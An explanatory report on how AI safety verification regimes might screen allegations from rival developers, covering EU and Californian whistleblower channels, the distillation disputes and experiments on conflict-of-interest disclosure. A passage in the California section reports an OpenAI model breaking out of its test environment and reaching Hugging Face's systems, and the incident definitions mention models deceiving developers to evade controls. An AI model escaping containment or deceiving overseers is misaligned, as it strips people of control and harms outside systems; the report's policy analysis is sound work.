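# Screening competitor-sourced allegations in AI safety verification regimes

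## What competitor-sourced allegations are and why they need screening

A competitor-sourced allegation is a report that an AI developer has broken a safety commitment, where a rival files the report, pays for it, encourages it or supplies the information behind it. One such commitment is to test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, before anyone puts it to use. Developers make some of these commitments voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now make others binding. A verification regime consists of the rules and bodies that check whether developers keep their commitments.

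Competitors may notice things that a regulator would miss, because they employ people who understand the technology and hire from the same pool of staff as the companies they accuse. They also profit when the accused has to delay a product, so a regime that accepts their reports needs to screen them. It has to receive, log and acknowledge each report (intake), then make a first decision to close, hold, refer or investigate it (triage).

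In a hypothetical case, Developer A and Developer B have agreed to finish a set of dangerous-capability tests on every new model before using it, even internally. An employee of Developer B then reports that Developer A's staff used a new model before A had finished the tests. Nobody outside A can examine the model, because A hasn't released it. When the report arrives, it is hard to tell whether the employee is right, has garbled a rumour, or is lying to slow A down.

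### What insiders add to audits and published frameworks

Most verification starts from the developer's own disclosures. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes the current rules. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation for departing from it. The developer also reports its own critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also bring in outside evaluators for most new models, and are advised to give them at least 20 business days of access before release.

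Little of that would expose A's breach quickly. The outside evaluators test the model in the period leading up to release, and A's staff were using it before then. A writes the summary of internal use itself, and the state may not receive it until months later.

An insider, someone who learned of the alleged breach through work for the accused developer, could have known on the first day. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public, regulators and even AI workers to learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards, and that it matters most for dangers that arise before release. "Only" may be too strong, because an auditor with standing access to A's usage logs could find the same thing, though Kodama and Chen describe no rule that gives an auditor such access.

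Recent proposals for AI treaties also rely on insiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among its methods and rates both as highly feasible within a year. It rates a scheme in which AI systems would inspect sensitive data and output only a verdict as moderately feasible, with a timeline of one to four years. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whistleblowers supplement the intelligence states gather themselves. They also deter secret training runs, since anyone planning one must consider that team members who find the work dangerous might report it.

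*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses the obstacles more fully. A developer or state under inspection might retaliate against whistleblowers, or block or alter their messages. One remedy is to have every employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that whistleblowers don't stand out. This would be hard at companies such as the chipmaker TSMC or the cloud provider AWS, which each have around 100,000 employees. All three works concern agreements between states, and they support the use of insiders with argument more than with experience from AI.

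### Four kinds of allegation

The simplest kind of competitor-sourced allegation is one that a company files under its own name. The company knows what passes through its own systems and what its customers and suppliers tell it, but usually little about what happens inside the accused developer. If Developer B filed against Developer A this way, it would probably be passing on something it had heard. B could benefit by delaying A, winning a contract that A loses, or getting a regulation it already wanted. But everyone can see that B made the allegation, and its reputation could suffer if the claim turns out to be unfounded.

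A rival's employee who files an allegation alone, as in the case of A and B, may know things that the employer doesn't, because researchers change companies and keep talking to former colleagues. But these second-hand accounts tend to lose important details, such as whether the "new model" was a finished system or an experimental version that the promise never covered. The employee has less to gain than the company and more mixed motives. They own shares in B, but they may also hold a grudge from an earlier job at A or be truly alarmed. B may not welcome the report, since A could respond by scrutinizing B more closely.

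The best evidence will often come from people with serious conflicts of interest. An insider at A whom B encourages, pays or later hires can supply test schedules, access records and internal messages. Payment gives that person a reason to embellish. It also gives B a way to obtain A's trade secrets under cover of a safety report, and Transformer notes that executives already fear losing secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A later job at B is harder to interpret, because it may be a reward or simply where a specialist goes after falling out with A.

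Payment alone does not mark an allegation as competitor-sourced, because verification regimes might also pay whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests this and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips help to bring about. A public programme of that sort pays after an authority has established a violation, whereas a rival can pay for the accusation itself.

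Allegations can also come from third parties that a rival funds, such as a research group, a campaign organisation or a law firm. They will mostly know what is public, namely A's framework, its release dates and the behaviour of its released models. Careful analysts can find real inconsistencies in that material, but they would miss internal use of an unreleased model unless an insider came forward. These third parties stand to gain continued funding, which is probably the hardest interest to spot because the rival may have given the money years earlier as a general grant that never mentioned A.

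A report can move from one kind to another as facts emerge. If B's lawyers drafted the employee's letter, the company is filing through the employee. If the employee's source is a friend at A who has a job offer from B, the allegation originates with an insider, and the friend's motives matter more than the employee's.

### The two errors

The triage body, which makes the first decision on a report, can act on a false report or dismiss a true one.

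If a verifier acts on a false report about Developer A from a competitor, Developer B, A may have to pause a model, hand over confidential records and reassure customers about a breach that never happened. B benefits and learns that accusing works. Honest reporters suffer later, when people have become used to discounting reports. A sincere employee who passes on a garbled rumour can do A just as much damage as someone who knowingly lies.

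When the triage body dismisses a true report, most of the harm falls on people who never hear about the report. Developer A's staff keep using a model whose dangers nobody has measured, which puts the public at risk. If Developer B kept its own promise, it loses time relative to a competitor that didn't. Any insider who supplied the information took a risk for nothing, and colleagues who saw this happen will be slower to come forward.

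A wrongly accused company can complain through its lawyers and press office, but the people whom a dismissed report would have protected usually don't know they have a complaint. A triage body that responds to pressure will therefore probably drift towards dismissing too many reports. The stakes also rise with each step, from opening a file to suspending a model, so each step should require stronger evidence than the last.

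Ignoring everyone with a stake would be a bad rule, because a reporter's motive helps explain why they spoke up but doesn't settle whether the breach happened. The weight of a bare accusation depends on the probability that this reporter would file it if the breach had happened, divided by the probability that they would file it if it hadn't. Self-interest can raise both probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a breach by A was 10 per cent before its rival B reported one. If B would file a report 60 per cent of the time after a real breach and 10 per cent of the time without one, the report raises the chance of a breach to 40 per cent. If B would file half the time even without a breach, the report raises it only to about 12 per cent. The weight of the report therefore depends on how readily B would accuse A without cause, and the risk of exposure can deter it from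 doing so, however much it would enjoy A's embarrassment. A rival that kept the same promise also has an honest reason to watch for cheating, because it loses time to a competitor that cheats. If the report includes an access log, an investigator can test the log without first determining anyone's motives.

### The distillation complaints

A real dispute among AI developers shows how complicated such allegations can get. It concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common and not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. The alleged breach is therefore of terms of use, whereas Developer A's would be of a safety commitment. The accusers were also the alleged victims and held the traffic records themselves, an advantage that Developer B would not have. In both cases, though,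 the accusers are companies that openly accuse rivals and have plenty to gain.

OpenAI wrote to a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced them through internet addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and, in some cases, observations by industry partners.

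Outsiders could check very little of this because Anthropic published only totals, a description of its methods and an approximation of one typical prompt, without the logs or account records. In the same post, it argued that the findings strengthen the case for US chip export controls, which it supports and which would hold back the companies it was accusing. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to want the logs, but it doesn't justify assuming that the counts are wrong.

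On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three firms Anthropic had accused, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models each company drew on and the skills it was after, but don't explain how the agencies traced the traffic.

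Parts of those entries look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. It is also unclear how much independent support the advisory provides. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, and if the agencies worked mainly from such material, they were repeating Anthropic's complaint under their own name.

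The three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese government responded on the industry's behalf in September. Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, urging Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", but Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that she also said she had not read the specific reports. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In the same statement, it defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, a separate defence that does not depend on the claims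 being false.

A more specific rebuttal had come in July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained K3 in the fifteen days since Anthropic's Fable 5 went public on 1 July. The timing is some evidence against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable 5. But Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 dates from 9 June, and a developer can add another model's outputs late in training. The timing also has no bearing on the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic had reported in February.

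The best independent evidence came from Reuters reporters, who reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread into mainstream industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). Alibaba's own researchers had described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller versions of the company's Qwen models, so the accused side has itself acknowledged the practice. The documents do not confirm the alleged fraudulent accounts or Anthropic's totals. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

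China's internet regulator took up the part of Anthropic's complaint that affected Chinese users, even though it had good reason to distrust an American accuser. Anthropic alleged in September that DeepSeek and Moonshot had routed live customer conversations, some with sensitive information, through Claude, according to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the regulator then began investigating both companies over possible data leaks.

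### Where a rival can send a report

The channels described in Kodama and Chen's guide are for a developer's own employees, and the incident rules require developers to report on themselves. The guide mentions no channel for rivals. But it covers California law and the EU rules, not private agreements between developers, which leaves open whether any such agreement has one.

The closest proposal to an office for receiving such allegations is in the draft superintelligence treaty, which provides for an "Information Consolidation division" that all parties can trust with their information. The parties would be competing states, so much of the information the division received would come from competitors. The American companies in the distillation dispute had no such office to report to. They took their allegations to Congress and US authorities and published them on their own websites.

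## Deciding who may report and through which channel

A verification regime can take every report through one channel, or it can run separate channels for insiders, companies and the public. With a single channel, nobody has to work out which form applies to them, and the staff who read the reports can notice when a company and an anonymous engineer describe the same event. Separate channels let the regime ask more of some reporters than of others. For example, it can ask a company with lawyers to name the commitment it thinks a rival has broken, but not ask this of an engineer who may only be able to describe what happened. However, the designers of separate channels have to foresee who will want to report, because anyone they overlook will have no channel to use.

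Insiders seem to want an obvious place to report concerns. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, surveyed staff at leading AI companies in 2025. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes one respondent who wanted to feel certain that using a channel was "both authorized and appropriate".

### The EU AI Office's three routes

The European Union chose separate channels for reporting to its AI Office, which offered three by August 2026. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

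The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports. It is offered to individuals "who are professionally connected" to providers, the Act's term for companies that develop AI models and systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. AIWI adds suppliers and notes that people outside the EU can also use the tool.

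Any person or organisation willing to give a name, including a rival, can use the complaint tool under Article 85 of the Act. But the tool covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and the European Commission tells complainants not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model developers. Every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities would come under Article 55.

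Complaints about Articles 53 to 55 go through a separate channel under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model. The complainant signs a form, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and gives reasons for the complaint and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

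Some companies will hesitate to report a developer. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and the accused developer can read it when preparing a defence. A company that relies on the developer's model would therefore be openly accusing its own supplier.

### What a rival can do about Articles 53 to 55

Suppose Developer B wants to complain under its own name that Developer A skipped evaluations that Article 55 requires. The Article 85 tool does not accept complaints on this subject, and Article 89(2) lets B complain only if it is a downstream provider. B could argue that it is one, because Article 3(68) of the Act defines a downstream provider as a company whose AI system integrates a model, even if the company developed that model itself. B presumably sells a chatbot built on its own model. The European Commission seems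 to read Article 89(2) more narrowly, because it describes it as a route for systems that contain a model "from another provider".

B could also qualify by building a product on A's model, if A's terms of use allow it. The Commission's instructions set no minimum size for the product, so even a minor one might be enough. Or B could persuade one of A's customers to file a complaint, which would still be competitor-sourced but would carry only the customer's name.

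Even a genuine customer of A might have a complaint rejected in this case. The European Commission accepts complaints only about developers "that have placed such models on the EU market", and A hasn't released the new model. A may still count as such a developer because it presumably has older models on the market, but it is unclear whether the Commission would accept a complaint about a model that no customer has seen.

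Article 90 helps B a little. It allows the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, to send the Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model. But the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for classing a model as a systemic risk. A skipped test alone is therefore not grounds for an alert.

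B could still send its evidence to the panel, or write to the AI Office, which can look into a developer on its own initiative. A well-documented letter might work, but the Act gives B no right to have either body consider it or to hear what that body decided, so Article 90 leaves most of the gap open.

B has no obvious form for reporting under its own name, but its employees can report anonymously through the whistleblower tool. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and B's employees have one because B is a provider. The Office may have meant a connection to the accused company, but it can't easily check where an anonymous reporter works. This is a bad arrangement if the worry is rivals' motives, because B risks its reputation only when it signs a complaint. A regime that gives companies no channel will probably receive their complaints anyway, through their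 employees.

### Who American law protects

Being allowed to file a report doesn't protect a person from retaliation by their employer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition leaves out contractors, although an earlier draft included them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

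Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, but only about a danger or breach at the developer they work for. The law would therefore protect a safety tester at A who reported the skipped tests, but not a salesperson at A or anyone at B.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is broader and covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of a state or federal statute to the government or to a manager. Kodama and Chen summarise it as protection for reporting one's own employer, but the wording they quote doesn't specify who must have broken the statute. On that wording, B could not sack its employee for telling the Attorney General that A had violated SB 53.

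Whether A has violated SB 53 depends on where it made its promise. A published safety framework is binding, and it has to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally". If A's framework promised to finish the tests before such use, A has probably broken the law. If A made the promise only in a private agreement with B, A may not have violated any statute, and section 1102.5 then wouldn't protect an employee who reported the breach.

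New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Kodama and Chen call it largely similar to SB 53. It does not appear to contain an equivalent of SB 53's protection for covered employees, so staff would have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers current and former employees and individual contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that section 740, unlike most states' laws, also protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger to the public when nobody has broken a law. But it applies only to reports about the practices of the reporter's own employer, so it too leaves out B's employee.

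The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced the latest version, a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. All three were still proposals in August 2026.

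The Senate bill would forbid employers to punish someone for reporting an "AI violation" to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a manager. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". It can be another company's, so B could not lawfully punish an employee for reporting A. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that the definition leaves out breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53, and that a whistleblower who relies on the danger would have to prove both the danger and the poor response. This is especially hard when A has skipped tests, because without measurements of what A's model can do, nobody can be very specific about the danger.

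Gitau and colleagues would also extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They mainly have in mind researchers at independent testing organisations, who often work with a developer without being its employees or contractors. Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law against corporate fraud, suggests that such definitions matter a great deal. The Labor Department read the law narrowly, which led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company.

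### Why insiders should not report through a rival

American law also makes it risky for an insider at A to pass evidence to B. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider who gave the same document to B would not have that immunity.

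The Institute for Law & AI warns that without a limit on who may receive protected reports, companies could obtain secrets by poaching their competitors' staff. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) approve of a similar limit in the federal bill, which protects reports on dangers only when they go to appropriate officials or stay inside the company. The bill would probably not protect an employee who went to the press or a watchdog group.

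The same limit is a problem for any private triage body that developers set up among themselves, because most of these protections don't cover reports to a body that is neither a government agency nor the reporter's employer. If a lawyer received the reports, the trade-secret immunity might cover some of them, but only where the reporter suspects a violation of law. The developers would do better to promise in their founding agreement that they won't punish people for reporting to the body, or enforce confidentiality agreements or trade-secret claims against them for doing so.

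### When EU law protects a rival's employee

Article 4 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who learned of a breach in a "work-related context". It lists workers, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers people whose job has ended and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. Since August 2026, people whose contracts come under EU law have had these protections when they report breaches of the AI Act.

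The directive's definitions include breaches at an organisation other than the reporter's own workplace, if the reporter is or was in contact with it through work. An employee of B could count as a protected reporter after working at A, interviewing there, or dealing with A on a supply contract or a joint testing project. An employee who heard a rumour from a friend over dinner probably would not. A conversation between researchers at a conference is harder to classify, and a court would probably look at whether B's employee was there for work.

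The reporter must also have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. A reporter who makes an honest mistake keeps the protection, which matters for second-hand accounts like the one in the case of A and B.

According to Kodama and Chen, each signatory of the EU's Code of Practice has made a narrower promise, which helps A's own staff but not B's. The signatory will not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about risks from its models that they acquired through work for the signatory.

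### California's public incident route

SB 53 also created a reporting channel for people with no connection to a developer. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents to the agency. The statute doesn't bar competitors, so both B and its employee could file there.

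The office must review incident reports from frontier developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. If B has trained a large enough model, it is also a frontier developer and could argue that the office must review its report about A. The legislators were probably thinking of developers reporting their own incidents.

The subject matter is a bigger obstacle. A critical safety incident involves one of four things: injury or death after someone tampers with or steals a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A skipped test is none of these, so B's employee would be using the wrong form unless the untested model was later involved in such an incident.

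The portal may be more useful to companies harmed by another company's model. Sayidali and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A company in that position has direct evidence from its own systems, even if it competes with the developer. But a break-in that injured nobody might not meet the statutory definition.

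### What developers' own policies cover

Developers write their internal whistleblowing policies mainly for people who work for or with them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored eight developers' policies in November 2025. For full marks on who is protected, a policy had to cover current, former and prospective employees, contractors, shareholders, suppliers and people who help someone report. It did not have to cover competitors. Anthropic and Google scored 10 out of 10; OpenAI scored 3; Meta, xAI and Alibaba each scored 2; and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

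Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also received full marks for explicitly protecting reports that a developer had broken its safety framework, and the other five received none. These scores rate the policies and are little evidence of how the companies treat people who use them. Some policies were also hard to obtain. Anthropic scored 0 and Google 2 for making theirs easily accessible to everyone covered, so a supplier or former employee might not know about the protection.

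SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. A safety tester at developer A could use that channel. An employee of its competitor, B, could send A a message but has no reason to expect A's policy to apply.

### The UK drug industry's rule for company complaints

Drug companies in the UK have long been able to bring formal complaints against each other to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which handles alleged breaches of the industry's code of practice. The code deals largely with how companies promote medicines. The process is a precedent for rivals policing shared rules, though it provides no evidence about AI developers.

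Paragraph 5.11 of the PMCPA's *Actions on Complaints* sets conditions that apply only to complaints from drug companies. The company's chief executive or equivalent must sign the complaint or authorise it in writing, and the complaint must state which clauses of the code the rival has allegedly breached. Before complaining, the company must tell the rival that it plans to do so and offer talks at a senior level. The PMCPA accepts the complaint only if the rival refused or the talks failed. If the official preparing the case thinks the company hasn't met the condition on talks, the company can take the question to an independent referee.

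Other complainants face lighter rules. The PMCPA encourages them to try the accused company's own procedures first but doesn't require it, and its staff can identify the relevant clauses for them. It does ask about their interests, including whether they work for a competitor.

For AI developers, the signature looks like the most valuable part of the rule. It makes a senior person answerable for the accusation and stops a company from later blaming an overeager employee. Citing clauses also helps, because B must check whether the promise covered internal use of that model. Neither condition takes much effort or tips off the accused.

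The value of the talks is more doubtful. They can clear up misunderstandings with little effort, such as when the model is only an experimental version, and they spare the triage body minor quarrels. In a dispute about an advertisement, a warning does little damage to the evidence because the advertisement is already public. But the evidence against A consists of access logs and test schedules that A controls. With a few weeks' notice, A could delete records, backdate a test report or work out who talked. Its staff could also keep using an untested model during those weeks.

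B and A might also settle quietly. A could agree to delay its release by a month, or to overlook a similar lapse by B, and B would then have no reason to complain. Nobody outside the two companies would learn that the tests had been skipped. This secrecy matters more here than in a commercial dispute, where the complaining company bears much of the harm, because here the public bears most of it. Private talks between rivals about release dates could also break competition law.

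The PMCPA makes an exception that fits the case of A and B fairly well. A company doesn't have to offer talks when it alleges that a rival has broken an undertaking given to the PMCPA itself. A developer that promises a verification regime it will complete its tests has made a similar commitment, although in the drug industry an undertaking normally follows an earlier ruling against the company.

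The UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), also treats competitors differently from consumers. It normally expects a competitor to raise its concerns with the advertiser before complaining. It also names competitors who complain but keeps the identities of members of the public confidential. Like the PMCPA, it mostly deals with material that anyone can see, so its example gives little support for requiring competitors to talk to the accused company first when the allegation is about secret internal use.

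An AI regime could reverse the order, so that B files first and the triage body then decides whether talks are safe. The triage body could allow talks for disputes about public documents or what a commitment means, set a short deadline, and require both companies to report any settlement. It would rule out talks whenever the accused company could destroy the evidence.

### Routing the four kinds of allegation

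A single point of entry with different conditions for organisations and individuals would avoid the gap in the EU's system, where a rival company may have no form to use. Reporters wouldn't have to choose the right office, and the triage body could move a report from one set of conditions to the other as facts emerged. Companies might send employees to file as individuals to escape the stricter conditions for organisations. The regime can reduce that risk by asking every reporter whether their employer knew of the report or helped with it, and by treating the report as the company's if it did.

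The table applies this approach to the four kinds of competitor-sourced allegation. The last column lists public authorities that might also take the report if the alleged breach falls under laws they enforce.

| Kind of allegation | Conditions for filing with the triage body | Public authorities that might take it |
|---|---|---|
| A company files under its own name | A senior executive signs and cites the commitment; no talks with the accused before filing | California's Attorney General or the AI Office, by letter; Article 89(2) if the company builds on the accused's model |
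| A rival's employee files alone | The employee explains how they learned of the breach; no signature from the employer and no need to cite clauses | California's Attorney General; possibly the AI Office's whistleblower tool |
| An insider files after a rival encourages, pays or hires them | The insider files directly and gives no documents to the rival | California's Attorney General or a federal authority; the AI Office's whistleblower tool |
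| A third party that a rival funds files | A senior officer signs, cites the commitment and names the funder | Article 85 for finished products; California's portal for critical safety incidents |

In the running case, B's employee would file as an individual. They would describe what they heard, when and from whom, and say whether they had seen any documents. If the triage body found that B's lawyers had drafted the report, it would ask for an executive's signature and treat B as the complainant. It would not send the employee to talk to A first, because A holds the logs.

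The employee should also encourage the friend at A to report directly, without sending any files to B. The friend knows more and, as an insider, has a better claim to legal protection. If A's published framework contained the promise, either of them could also report to California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalty under SB 53. If the promise exists only in the agreement between A and B, the Attorney General may have no breach to pursue, and the triage body may be the only body that can take the report.

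## Asking reporters to declare their interests

A triage body will want to know what Developer B's employee stands to gain before it weighs the employee's report. The answer could affect both whether the law should protect the employee from retaliation and how much weight the report deserves, which people often treat as one decision. Under European whistleblower law, protection does not depend on the reporter's motive. Several regulators ask complainants about their interests, though they use the answers in different ways.

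### Motive and legal protection

*Emerging criminal and human rights issues related to whistleblowing* describes the recurring question of whether someone who reports wrongdoing for financial gain still counts as a whistleblower. Under recital 32 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, a reporter's motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection". (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law and precede its binding articles.) Protection depends instead on whether the reporter reasonably believed the report was true, so someone who deliberately lies is not protected.

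Recital 36 justifies protecting reporters on the ground that they depend for work on the people they might anger. A grudge or a shareholding doesn't reduce that dependence.

B's employee is therefore more likely to lose protection for passing on poorly supported information than for owning shares in B. Recital 43 excludes people who pass on "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay", but it covers those who raise reasonable suspicions without positive evidence. A detailed account from a friend who works at A is probably enough for a reasonable suspicion, while a story going round B's office probably isn't.

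Payment matters in one situation, because Recital 30 excludes from the directive's protection informants whom national authorities have registered as such and who report in return for a reward. That exclusion doesn't obviously apply to an insider at A who took money from B, so the insider might still be protected even though the payment gives triage staff a good reason to be careful. The rules may change, since NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, has asked for targeted amendments as part of a review of the directive.

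### How three regulators ask about interests

A reporter's interests affect how much weight a report should carry. Under paragraph 5.9 of its procedure, the UK drug industry's PMCPA asks complainants whether they have any commercial, financial or other interest in the matter or in the accused company, unless the complaint already covers this. Its examples are being an employee or ex-employee, or having an interest in a competitor. The PMCPA tells the accused company the answer and normally prints it in the case report. It doesn't ask drug companies that complain, because their interest is obvious.

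The PMCPA particularly needs this information because it doesn't investigate. According to its *Responding to a complaint*, it judges every case on the evidence the parties provide. A triage body that could demand A's access logs would have less need to know the employee's background.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission asks for much less. On the SEC's *Form TCR*, which people use to report securities fraud, tipsters give their occupation and state whether they have ever worked for the accused. They also answer questions about eligibility for an award, such as whether they have relatives at the SEC or learned the facts through a legally required audit. The form has no question about whether they work for a competitor or have bet on the accused's share price falling. But the SEC does ask how, and from whom, they got the information, which is worth copying because the answer can lead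 investigators towards someone with first-hand knowledge. Anyone who wants an award must sign under penalty of perjury.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 773/2004* (2004), only someone with a "legitimate interest" may lodge a formal complaint that a company has broken EU competition law. Mondaq's *Complainants and third parties in Commission competition proceedings* gives direct competitors and customers as the main examples. The complainant states its position in relation to the accused company, how the conduct affects it and what it wants the Commission to do, and declares that it is acting in good faith. If the Commission plans to reject the complaint, it must give reasons and let the complainant respond. People who send an informal tip can stay anonymous but don't get these rights.

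The antitrust approach suits a company like B, which has a real grievance if it kept the promise and A didn't. When B files under its own name, the useful questions are how the breach affects B and what B wants done. Anthropic volunteered what it wanted done when it tied its distillation findings to export controls.

### What people do after disclosing a conflict

A declaration is supposed to help readers allow for the reporter's interests. Experiments suggest that readers don't allow for them enough, and that disclosure can make the advice worse.

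Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results and adds a second experiment on house prices. In the first experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read a suggestion and made a guess. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high. Some of the estimators received a printed note about this conflict of interest.

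The second experiment had 261 participants and used four Pittsburgh houses. Each adviser kept the same estimator for four rounds and had better price information, and some had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict, estimator not told | Conflict, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
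| Coins: size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: advice (true average $190,384) | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisers with a conflict inflated their advice more when the estimator knew about the conflict. With the coins, their suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and $7.10 with it. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount their advice, or that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

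A flaw in the coin experiment was that people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pulled their estimates closer to the truth. The house experiment largely avoided this problem. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $14,000 more than those who didn't, but the advice they received was about $19,000 higher. The resulting difference in average estimates could be due to chance, but the drop in their earnings was statistically significant.

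The house experiment later appeared in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The psychologist Sunita Sah repeated it and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. There was little or no sign that estimators discounted the advice more or became less accurate. When Sah pooled the two studies, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure.

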